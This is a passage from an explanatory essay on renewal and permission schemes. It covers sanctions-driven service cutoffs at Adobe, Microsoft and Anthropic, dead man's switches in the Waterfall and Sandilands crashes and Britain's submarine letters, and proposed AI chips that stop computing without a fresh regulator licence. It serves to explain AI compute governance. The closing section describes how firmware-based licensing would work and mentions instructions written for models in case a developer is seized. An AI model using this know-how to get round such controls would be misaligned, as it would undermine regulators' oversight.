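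If browsers reject the issuer altogether, its certificates fail as soon as the browser update arrives, whether they have a year left or a day. Sites with short certificates may recover faster, since they have to automate renewal. The CA/Browser Forum expects more dependable automation as a side benefit of its schedule. The Dutch vehicle registry had trouble in 2011 because it had to coordinate certificate changes with every organisation connected to it.

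Automation helps in such a crisis only if the software can switch to another issuer. Caddy, a web server, tries a second issuer by default if Let's Encrypt fails. If the site owner has published a list of permitted issuers, the second issuer must be on it. The other issuers would also need enough capacity for Let's Encrypt's customers, who would all arrive within days. Six-day certificates are a reasonable choice for a site that has tested switching to another issuer. For a site that depends on Let's Encrypt alone, 45-day certificates are safer, because the owner would have about two weeks to arrange a replacement.

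## Sanctions and software: Adobe in Venezuela, Microsoft at Nayara Energy

DigiNotar's customers lost their certificates because an intruder had used its signing keys. An issuer with secure keys and working servers can also refuse customers because a third party wants it to. In 2019 Adobe, the American maker of Photoshop, announced that it would close every account in Venezuela, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy. Both companies were responding to sanctions, not to anything the customers had done with the software.

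### Who can direct a working issuer

A government can direct an issuer by law. With sanctions, a state forbids companies under its jurisdiction from dealing with a named person, firm or country, and punishes those that do.

Without an order, pressure or the fear of an order can also cut off services or communication. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, seven weeks after The Guardian published allegations about an Israeli military unit. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) presented this to Microsoft's staff as the company's own decision. *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) reported that employees of one American human rights group had stopped answering emails from the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crimes court in The Hague, because they feared how the Trump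 administration might react.

An insider can also seize the issuer's powers. In November 2017 a Twitter customer-support worker deactivated Donald Trump's account on their last day, and Twitter took 11 minutes to restore it. A new owner or a faction on the board could do the same for much longer.

In all these cases, the holder's software requests permission and receives either a genuine refusal or nothing, and neither shows who gave the instruction. A breakdown can look the same to a single user, as with the global Outlook outage described in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026). The user can ask whether other customers are still connected, since an outage usually affects many of them and a targeted refusal doesn't, but this doesn't help if the issuer refuses everybody.

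The cause matters more when the holder seeks a remedy, because a government can lift its order, a court can enforce a contract, and an issuer can overrule a rogue employee.

### Adobe, October 2019

Programs such as Photoshop run on the customer's own computer but need a current subscription. According to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, they contact Adobe's servers every time the user opens them. If a program gets no response from the servers, or the customer has fallen behind on payments, it usually keeps working for another 14 days. Adobe can therefore disable a copy of Photoshop in Caracas remotely.

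In August 2019 Trump signed Executive Order 13884, titled "Blocking Property of the Government of Venezuela". In early October Adobe told its Venezuelan users that it would deactivate all their accounts to comply, and gave them until 28 October to download their files. Tom's Hardware reported that Adobe also refused refunds, saying the order required "the cessation of all activity", including refunds and credits. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the order covered the property of Venezuela's government, not business with private citizens. But in a statement to PetaPixel (2019), Adobe described a ban on almost all transactions between American companies and people in Venezuela.

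In the same statement, on 9 October, Adobe reversed the decision on refunds and promised that by the end of the month it would repay customers who had bought directly from it. It also exempted Behance, its site for displaying creative work (Thacker, 2019, *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions*).

Adobe then obtained a licence from the US government to supply all its Digital Media products in Venezuela, and could give customers access only while it had that permission. On its help page, Adobe told customers it would restore any lost access within a week and give them 90 free days, starting on 28 October for monthly subscribers.

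If TechPowerUp's figure for the grace period is right and Adobe's servers had stopped responding, somebody who last opened Photoshop on 28 October could have used it until 11 November. A grace period meant for outages would probably have lasted through the whole dispute. It would not have protected files stored on Adobe's servers, and the program might have stopped at once if the servers had replied that the account was closed. Customers who had bought Adobe's older programs outright and activated them once did not need a grace period.

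### Nayara Energy, July 2025

On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara Energy in its eighteenth package of sanctions against Russia. Nayara is an Indian company, but the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Its refinery in Gujarat can process 400,000 barrels a day. According to S&P Global, Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of the country's petrol stations.

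By Monday 28 July, Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara, including Outlook email and Teams messaging. Nayara complained that Microsoft was relying on a "unilateral interpretation" of European sanctions (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). Nayara also argued that its licences were valid and that Microsoft should have given notice.

Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, which allows a judge to protect one side temporarily while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. On 28 July Judge Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice, requiring Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the hearing. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was talking to the EU about continuing to serve Nayara.

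Nayara withdrew its petition. The judge, quoted in *Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025), saw no reason to keep the case pending once Microsoft had restored the services, and he left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour, but the judge did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut Nayara off.

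During the suspension, Nayara used email from Rediff, an Indian internet company. Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reported that Rediff could supply basic email but could not recover the messages and files that Microsoft held. Switching to a second issuer helps much less if the first still has the holder's data.

The effect on the refinery is harder to judge. Nayara cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

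Microsoft, an American company, had applied European sanctions to Nayara Energy, an Indian customer. An issuer that sells worldwide has to consider the laws of every government that can fine it, so a holder can lose service because of a law made in neither its own country nor the issuer's. Microsoft restored the service while the sanctions were still in force, which suggests that it had some choice about how to apply them.

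### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor, after the court's judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and a former defence minister. Under the order, anyone who gives Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risks fines and prison. On 15 May Quell reported, citing ICC staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to a request for comment.

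Microsoft later told the Danish press that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the International Criminal Court. It did not deny that Khan had lost his account, and the same statement mentioned "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". Headlines such as heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* made the denial sound broader than it was.

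Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account in consultation with the court and had since changed its policy. When the United States sanctioned four more ICC judges that June, Microsoft said it had not suspended their accounts.

Microsoft has given different accounts of who decided to terminate Khan's service. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the ICC had made the decision. According to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), one MP objected that Khan would hardly have chosen to stop using his own account. Milward replied that the ICC, like Parliament, switches its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to a summary of The Register's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament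 to correct US sanction evidence*. The company returned to its earlier statement that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process.

The account was disabled because of the sanctions, whoever disabled it. According to *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, a forum repost of a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt, the court now wants to replace the Microsoft programs on its workstations with OpenDesk, a German office suite. OpenDesk is open source, so the court can run it on its own servers without anyone's renewed permission. The switch would protect only the court's software, not bank accounts such as Khan's in Britain, which were also blocked.

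### Why the power to refuse attracts pressure

Critics of renewal schemes can use these cases to argue that anyone who builds a power to withhold renewal will attract people who can force them to use it. This argument needs four premises.

1. Withholding renewal stops a holder cheaply and from a distance.
2. The issuer has staff, money or equipment that somebody can threaten.
3. Somebody able to make that threat wants particular holders stopped.
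4. Refusing those holders costs the issuer less than resisting the threat.

The first premise describes the purpose of a renewal scheme. The second is true of any company, although a threat is less effective if permission requires signatures from several countries, as it would under some proposals for AI chips.

The third depends on what the holders do. Governments had little reason to want *The Crew* switched off, but they have more reason to cut off a refinery or a war crimes prosecutor. Those who run a renewal scheme for powerful or dangerous machines should therefore expect more pressure than those who run one for games.

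The fourth premise is the least certain. Adobe had to weigh American penalties against its sales in one country whose economy was collapsing, and Microsoft the risk of prosecution against a single user's account. An issuer in that position may refuse more people than the law requires, because governments punish companies for serving sanctioned customers but seldom for turning away permitted ones.

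Large customers can make a vendor more reluctant to cut off service. Milward told the MPs that if Microsoft willingly cut off its customers, it "would not have a business for very long". He also argued that the United States had little reason to cut off an ally that bought its technology. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered that Washington had been threatening to invade Greenland. Another MP, Charlie Maynard, said the US government had much more power over Microsoft than anybody else did. At Nayara, though, a lawsuit in India and the importance of the Indian market seem to have outweighed Microsoft's worries about European sanctions.

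Nobody can calculate from these cases how often such pressure succeeds, because companies that quietly resist or comply don't make the news. But governments' sanctions did affect Adobe's and Microsoft's customers through subscriptions that the companies had built to collect payment.

### Sanctions as a legitimate use

A defender of sanctions would reply that an issuer should obey the law. European governments openly agreed to reduce Russia's oil income, and they expect software companies to comply just as banks do. If an issuer were beyond the reach of any law, nobody could stop it from serving criminals or mistreating its customers. This is a good reply, and it means that capture, or using an issuer for ends its holders did not accept, isn't always wrong.

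The reply justifies only the refusals that the law requires, and issuers often can't limit their refusals to those. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that Anthropic couldn't identify its users' nationalities in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

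Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, in a statement quoted by LBC, and said the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The government revoked the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on remote servers and need permission for every request, so customers had no grace period. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

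Governments also disagree about which sanctions are legitimate, and a licence server can enforce one view as easily as another. Trump accused the ICC of "illegitimate and baseless actions", while the court's president called the sanctions a serious attack on the international rule of law.

### What courts and contracts can do

Nayara got its email back two days after the court issued notice, so a lawsuit can work quickly even without a judgment. But Nayara had advantages that few holders share. It was paying Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, over which an Indian court had jurisdiction, and it had the money and national importance to get attention. A Venezuelan illustrator with a monthly subscription had little prospect of suing Adobe in time. Because the judge never ruled on the merits, a company in Nayara's position can't rely on the case as a precedent.

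Courts in the sanctioning country can also help, but slowly and one person at a time. Eric Iverson, an American lawyer at the ICC, sued the Trump administration and won temporary protection from prosecution in May 2025. Quell reported that other Americans at the court would have to bring their own cases.

Suppliers have also made promises in advance. In April 2025, two weeks before the report about Khan's email, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that if any government ordered the company to suspend or cease its European operations, "we will go to court" (Fortune, 2025). If Microsoft lost, it would put continuity arrangements in place, according to *Microsoft says it will 'vigorously' contest any government orders* (Chan, 2025). The plan included storing backup copies of Microsoft's code in Switzerland and giving European partners the legal right to use them, similar to the escrow arrangements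 for games.

Microsoft's promise to go to court doesn't commit it to serving a customer while the case continues, or after Microsoft loses. A contract also can't exempt an American company from American criminal law. The promise might not even have covered the sanctions on Khan, by Microsoft's reasoning, because Smith spoke of orders to suspend operations in Europe and the company maintains that it never suspended its services to the ICC.

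Arrangements that put another company in charge of the servers offer more protection. In November 2025 the German software company SAP agreed to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients of its Delos Cloud in emergencies, including sanctions, according to Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025). Milward told the MPs about a similar option, Azure Local, which can run some kinds of work disconnected from Microsoft for a time. Both work like a long grace period. A disconnected system would presumably stop receiving Microsoft's security fixes, so it would become less secure over time, like a PC with expired Secure Boot certificates.

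### Europe's response in 2026

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission (2026) proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly because of the risk that foreign decisions could disrupt services in Europe. Public bodies would have to assess that risk before buying cloud services, then choose a provider that meets one of four levels of assurance. William Fry gives the Commission's estimates for most of the levels, and the figure for level 3 is the remainder.

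| Level | Share of existing public work | Main conditions for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 70% | Keeps infrastructure and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | About 20% | Also keeps operating staff in the EU. If foreign-controlled, guarantees continuity and avoids exposure to foreign sanctions |
| 3 | About 9% | Has its ownership and control in the EU, or in an approved country that cannot compel it to disrupt service |
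| 4 | About 1% | Has no foreign control, with no exception for approved countries, and controls all its software components |

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the strictest levels should ensure that nobody can activate a "kill switch", as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reported. Level 1 would do little to prevent that, because an American company can close an account on a server in Frankfurt as easily as on one in Virginia. About 70% of public work would therefore still depend on the provider's willingness to resist an order. Level 2 addresses the problem directly, but it requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee something its home government might forbid. William Fry expects that American companies may have to significantly separate their European operations to qualify.

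*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), written for the think tank Open Future, concludes that the proposed act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build European alternatives. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that other critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, and the law firm William Fry doesn't expect them to adopt it before 2027.

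Even at level 4, the provider would have to obey European sanctions. That is acceptable to a ministry in Paris or Berlin because its own government helps decide those sanctions. A company like Nayara would be no safer with a European supplier than with Microsoft. Nayara got its email back in two days, and might well have waited longer with a European supplier.

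## Dead man's switches: the Waterfall train and Britain's submarine letters

Adobe's and Microsoft's customers depended on companies for permission. With a *dead man's switch*, permission comes from a person who has to keep giving a signal, and the switch acts when the signal stops. The signal is meant to show that the person is present and fit to be in charge. On a train, the driver gives it by hand or foot, and the train brakes without it. Britain's nuclear submarines have a much slower arrangement, in which a commander who hears nothing from home for long enough opens a letter from the prime minister.

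### Pedals, handles and vigilance devices

The simplest dead man's control on a train is a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position. If the driver lets go, the control cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes. It works like a heartbeat with a validity period of almost zero. It fails closed, which suits a train because a stopped train is usually safe.

The Tangara, a double-deck electric train built for Sydney's railways from the late 1980s, had two dead man's controls, a pedal and a power handle. According to the New South Wales Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver had to either hold the pedal in a middle position, pressing neither too hard nor too lightly, or keep the handle twisted. The brakes triggered only if both conditions failed. This let drivers rest a hand or a foot, but it also meant that the train would not stop if a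 driver collapsed and let go of the handle while the pedal stayed in its middle position.

A *vigilance device* requires the driver to give a new response periodically. After a set period, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and finally applies the brakes if the driver still hasn't responded. Modern versions shorten the wait at high speed and count ordinary use of the controls as a response. According to the ministry, only these modern devices could complete the whole cycle in under 60 seconds.

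### Waterfall, January 2003

At 7.12 a.m. on 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. Soon afterwards the driver, or the driver's collapsing body, moved the power handle to full, where it stayed. About 70 seconds later the train entered a left-hand curve at roughly 117 km/h. The curve's speed limit was 60 km/h, and the train would overturn at about 110 km/h. All four cars rolled over, and the first two struck a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

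The state government set up a Special Commission of Inquiry under Peter McInerney, which held 77 days of public hearings. In its interim report of January 2004, summarised in NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident*, the commission found that the driver had a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his motionless legs kept the pedal in position. It ruled out deliberate conduct by the driver, a defect in the track, and any fault in the train other than the dead man's system.

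The ministry's investigators, who worked in parallel, found that setting the pedal on this train and five others took 84 to 96 newtons, about the weight of 9 or 10 kilograms. Once set, the pedal stayed down until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, or the weight of 4 to 5.5 kilograms. The specification gave no minimum for this release force. A driver therefore had to press firmly to start the train but could keep it running with about half as much force.

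The investigators then put three police officers of the dead driver's height and weight in a simulator and asked them to act unconscious. A person heavier than 110 kg, with both feet forward on the pedal, held it in place without trying. The driver had weighed about 118 kg. One foot was enough when the legs were crossed, and a foot caught under the cab heater also kept the pedal in place. Some volunteers kept the handle twisted while limp, but the investigators couldn't reproduce that reliably. Tests in the spare cab of a moving train confirmed the simulator results.

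After the accident, the pedal and handle passed their functional tests. The train had received the signal it was designed to accept.

The guard at the rear could also have stopped the train. He had an intercom, a bell and an emergency brake, and the State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, relied on guards as its other defence against a driver's collapse. But nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train. At least 37% of trains that January had exceeded the speed limit on the straight before the curve, so high speed there wasn't obviously a sign of trouble. He was probably also very tired. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake at the usual place, which was too late.

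### What the railway knew beforehand

An instructor at the State Rail Authority had reported the fault in November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service. He wrote that if he rested his feet towards the front of the pedal, his legs were heavy enough to keep it set while the train was under power. The manufacturer, Goninan, first replied that it couldn't reproduce the fault. In March 1991 it conceded that this was theoretically possible for a driver weighing more than 115 kg.

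Over the next 12 years, the railway collected letters, risk assessments and studies of adding a vigilance device, but the ministry found no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer. The news site WSWS (2003), which is run by a socialist party, reported testimony from a brake expert named Anderson, who had recommended a vigilance device for the Tangara in 1994 and 1999. Anderson said a railway committee dismissed the idea, arguing that the train's motion would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal. The later tests on a moving train showed that the committee was wrong.

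Routine maintenance could not have revealed the problem either. Every 90 days, an engineer pressed the pedal with one foot until a light came on. This tested whether the pedal would set, but the danger was that it wouldn't release.

Some drivers had also held the controls in place by wedging the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal, or by using elastic bands and bags on the handle. The investigators looked under the desks of 29 randomly chosen cars and found matching wear marks in every one. Eight also had a gum-like substance, apparently added to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, and there was no evidence that the driver killed at Waterfall ever held the controls this way.

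The commission's final report, in January 2005, made 177 recommendations, counting sub-parts. They included at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's incapacity on every train, and automatic train protection, which brakes a train that exceeds the permitted speed. *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), from Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, reproduces the government's replies. The government said that nearly all of its Sydney passenger trains already had two defences, but it counted trainstops, trackside devices that brake a train when it passes a red signal. A train with only a dead man's pedal and trainstops would have met the minimum and still overturned at Waterfall, because there was no red signal to trigger the trainstops.

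Automatic train protection took much longer. In 2016 the regulator accepted a simpler version than the one the commission had asked for, due across the network by December 2019. ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020) gave September 2022 as the new forecast for finishing installation on the Tangara trains, almost 20 years after the accident.

### Sandilands, November 2016

The driver at Waterfall was unconscious, but a driver can also stay upright with a hand on the controls while unaware of their surroundings. Rail UK reported that early on 9 November 2016, in darkness and heavy rain, a tram in Croydon, south London, entered a 20 km/h bend at 73 km/h. It overturned near Sandilands junction. Seven of the 69 passengers died and 61 were injured, 19 of them seriously.

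*Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon*, a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concludes that the driver had probably lost awareness for a time on a stretch of track that gave him little to do, possibly because of a microsleep, a brief and involuntary lapse into sleep. Lancefield and Hardy (2017) reported that the microsleep may have lasted up to 49 seconds. At the speed it was going when it reached the bend, the tram would cover about a kilometre in that time. The investigators thought the driver had then become confused about where he was.

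The tram's dead man's control did not stop it, presumably because the driver's hand never left the lever. RAIB made 15 recommendations, including automatic braking and systems that monitor a driver's alertness. The British rail regulator, ORR, prosecuted Transport for London and the company that ran the trams, and in July 2023 a court fined them a total of £14 million (ORR, *Sandilands tram incident*).

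An ordinary vigilance device might not have helped. If it requires a response 60 seconds after the last one, a 49-second lapse that begins in the first 11 seconds ends before the light comes on, so the device would miss about 18% of 49-second lapses (11 in 60). In the remaining cases the prompt would come during the lapse, and the alarm might wake the driver, but perhaps only a few seconds before the bend.

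| Control | What it measures | Unconscious driver at Waterfall | Inattentive driver at Sandilands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal or handle | Pressure or position | Did not stop the train | Did not stop the tram |
| Vigilance device | A response within a set time | One type in use on other Sydney trains would have braked in time | Might have missed the lapse |
| Automatic speed control | The vehicle's speed | Should have braked | Should have braked |

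The Waterfall entry for vigilance devices comes from a study that the Special Commission ordered. The ministry adds that on another line, a train could reach a dangerous speed before even the fastest device finished its cycle.

### A heartbeat proves only what it measures

The railway treated force on the pedal as evidence that the driver was conscious. It usually was, but the weight of a driver's leg still presses on the pedal after his heart has stopped. Other signals can persist in the same way. DigiNotar's status server kept returning "good" for forged certificates because it checked only whether they had been revoked. A program can keep sending heartbeats from one part of its code after the part that does the work has frozen.

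Goninan's lawyers argued that nobody can design a foot pedal without limitations. One likely reason is the force needed to hold the pedal down. A stiffer pedal would be harder to hold down by accident, because it would release even under a heavier leg, but it would also tire a conscious driver. Tangara drivers already complained of something like repetitive strain injury from the controls, and discomfort gives drivers more reason to wedge the pedal down with a flagstick.

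Frequent prompts produce false alarms. A fleet of 100 trains, each running ten hours a day with a vigilance prompt every minute, would generate 60,000 prompts a day. If alert drivers miss one prompt in 10,000, six trains a day will brake unnecessarily, and halving the interval to 30 seconds would make it twelve. Perhaps one driver in a fleet that size might collapse at the controls every several years, so almost every emergency stop would be a false alarm. Each one delays passengers and may throw some of them off their feet.

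Drivers who press the same button 600 times a day may also learn to do it without thinking, while barely watching the track. Counting ordinary use of the controls as a response reduces the number of prompts, but those movements can become habits too. Answering a prompt that required thought, such as reading out a number, would be better evidence of attention, but it would distract drivers from the signals ahead.

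Speed control avoids most of this because it responds to the train's speed rather than the driver's condition. It would have worked equally well whether the driver had fainted, dozed off or misjudged the curve. But it's expensive, as Sydney's long delay suggests, and it covers only the dangers its designers anticipated. If a driver were unconscious on a train travelling at a legal speed, something else would still have to stop the train before it reached people on the line.

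### Britain's letters of last resort

A train should brake within seconds if its driver stops responding. The commander of a British missile submarine is supposed to keep going for days without hearing from the government, and then follow instructions that the prime minister wrote in advance.

Britain has four such submarines, and Forces News reports that each carries an identical handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe inside another safe. In it, the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone with authority to give orders. Without such an arrangement, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the prime minister first. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, concludes that the submarines must therefore be able to fire without specific authorisation from the prime minister.

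The existence of the letters is well established. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* includes a news agency photograph of the commander of HMS Vigilant standing beside the safe. The rest of the procedure is much less certain.

According to an account quoted by Arms Control Wonk, the submarine's commander can search the airwaves for broadcasts but can't transmit a question, because enemy submarines might locate the signal. One of the last tests, over several days, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting its morning news programme, *Today*. The encyclopedia article *Letters of last resort* traces this to the historian Peter Hennessy, who wrote in 2001 that failure to pick up the programme for a few days "is regarded as the ultimate test". According to TWZ, the commander would first try several ways of hearing from the navy and the Ministry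 of Defence, and the length of the wait is only a rumour. The source for the radio test is therefore a respected historian's account, repeated many times, rather than a published order.

Forces News lists the four possible instructions, "as far as we know", as retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. Pollock's *Instructions to a Trident Submarine Commander in Case of Nuclear Attack* copies an older list from a 2002 magazine review of books by Hennessy and Percy Cradock. The options in that list are to join the Americans, sail to Australia, attack Moscow, or decide for himself. It doesn't include a plain order not to retaliate. The difference suggests that both lists paraphrase what insiders told writers, and a prime minister may be free to write something else.

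Official documents haven't settled the matter. Pashby's *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* reports that in 2026 the Ministry of Defence answered a freedom of information request by saying it held no information on the command options. This is weak evidence against the four options, since the prime minister writes the letters and another office could hold any guidance. *The bomber will always get through* (2024), from the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, argues that the letters have acquired an almost mythological status and matter less than people assume.

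If the radio test is real, it has the same weakness as the Tangara's pedal. A broadcast shows only that somebody is running a studio and a transmitter. An invader could keep *Today* on the air after killing the government, and the commander would leave the safe shut. Silence is also ambiguous, because it could result from a nuclear attack, a long power cut, jamming, or a fault in the submarine's receiver. Listening on several channels helps only if they can't all fail together, and one broken aerial might silence most of them.

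The commander also can't tell from silence who attacked. A letter that orders retaliation has to name a target in advance or leave the commander to work out who was responsible. Preset instructions for use after the issuer is gone generally have this problem, because the issuer writes them without knowing the circumstances and the holder can't ask what they mean (some AI developers now write such instructions for models, in case someone seizes control of the developer). Letting the commander decide solves the problem but gives one naval officer the prime minister's power. Placing the submarine under American command keeps the decision with an elected government, but only if that government has survived and is willing to decide.

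### When silence triggers an action

A permission holder that hears nothing can stop, hand control to someone else, or take some new action. The Tangara train at Waterfall was supposed to stop. A British submarine letter could tell the commander to hand control to the Americans, or to retaliate after losing contact with Britain.

How sure the holder should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability, given the silence, that the issuer really has gone. Let *M* be the harm from doing nothing if the issuer has gone, and *F* the harm from responding if the issuer is fine. Responding does less expected harm when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when

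*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For a train, the harm from a false alarm (*F*) is a delay, and the harm from missing a driver's collapse (*M*) may be several deaths. If *M* is 10,000 times as large as *F*, the train should brake whenever the chance that the driver has collapsed exceeds about 1 in 10,000. This is why railways can tolerate so many false alarms.

For a retaliatory strike, the ratio is reversed. Failing to retaliate after Britain has been destroyed doesn't add to the British dead. But if the commander fires because of a broken aerial while Britain is intact, the missiles could kill millions of people and provoke the attack that the submarine was there to prevent. If a mistaken strike is treated as 10,000 times worse than a missed one, the commander should fire only if at least 99.99% sure that Britain has been destroyed. A few days without a radio programme could hardly justify that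 much confidence.

Deterrence depends on what the enemy expects, and the enemy can't read the letter. A prime minister can therefore threaten retaliation in public and privately write an order not to carry it out. This answers defenders of retaliation who would object that the argument above leaves out deterrence, since an enemy who expected no response would be more likely to attack.

Handing the submarine to the Americans by mistake falls somewhere in between. If London turned out to be intact, Britain could take the submarine back unless the Americans had already used it.

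The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, that reportedly required more than a loss of contact to trigger a launch. Outsiders know about it mostly from former Soviet officers who spoke to Western researchers after the Cold War. On the usual account, it entered service in the mid-1980s and the leadership would switch it on only in a crisis. If instruments then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the high command, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders in flight to the surviving missiles. Accounts disagree about how much of this was automatic, and several former insiders say that the Soviet Union considered a version without any people and rejected it.

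If that account is right, a failed telephone line could not have started a war by itself, because the system also needed a prior decision by the leadership and physical evidence of an attack. Explosion sensors can fail too, but they are unlikely to fail at the same time as the communications unless one fault affects both. Britain's submarines can also reduce the risk by waiting. A hidden submarine can wait another week, during which the radio may come back, and still be able to fire, whereas a train may overturn if it delays braking by a minute.

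## AI chips that stop without a fresh licence

Since 2024 several researchers have proposed AI chips that would refuse to compute without a fresh licence, and so would stop within days of losing contact with the issuer. The main aims are to make smuggled and stolen chips useless, since their new owners couldn't get licences, and to let a regulator halt AI development in an emergency by granting no more licences.

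The idea grew out of American export controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022. Smugglers got around the controls, and a year later the Commerce Department asked for technical proposals to help enforce them. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed "operating licenses". A security module on each data-centre chip would block the chip unless it had an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The issuer could withhold renewal if, for example, the owner had broken an export agreement. In a report the same month, researchers at RAND called a similar scheme *offline licensing*, because the chip needs no network connection to check a licence.

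CNAS argued that such controls would let the United States replace broad export bans with narrower ones, which would give American chip makers a reason to build the controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) included offline licensing in a proposed worldwide "pause button" for training the most powerful models.

### What exists and what is only proposed

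As far as public documents show, no AI chip on sale needs a regulator's licence to keep running, but many of the necessary parts are already in products. Intel sells server processors with some functions locked until the customer buys a licence, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a commercial precedent. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip, checks at start-up that NVIDIA has signed its firmware, and can block a return to an older version. NVIDIA's licensing for virtual machines, described earlier, already slows machines whose licence has lapsed, but it wasn't built to resist an owner with physical access to the chip.

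CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an estimate that it would take about another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. In April 2026 that survey still classed off-switches built into chips as a plausible idea without a working prototype.

NVIDIA opposes the idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches into chips "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* also objects that kill switches create single points of failure, and distinguishes them from optional software that the user controls. NVIDIA has an obvious interest in selling unrestricted chips, but its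 objection deserves an answer, and it applies more to some of the designs below than to others.

The United States Congress has been considering a milder control, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country, but would not require them to stop working. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from the company, or signals from which a server can work out the chip's location. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such signals, says the software could not slow or disable a chip. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, for which the Chip Security Act had also been a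 candidate. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details of the largest of the three.

### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version of offline licensing that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six.

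Each licence is a small file containing the number of the chip it is for, a licence number, an allowance and the regulator's signature. The allowance is a number of *clock cycles*, the ticks that keep a chip's circuits in step. The chip uses the file as follows:

1. At start-up, the chip confirms that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, then looks for a licence in its permanent memory.
2. It checks that the licence has the right chip number, a higher licence number than any it has already used, and a sensible allowance (a negative one, for instance, would fail). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
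3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a usage meter. If it has no valid licence, it asks for one and does no computing.
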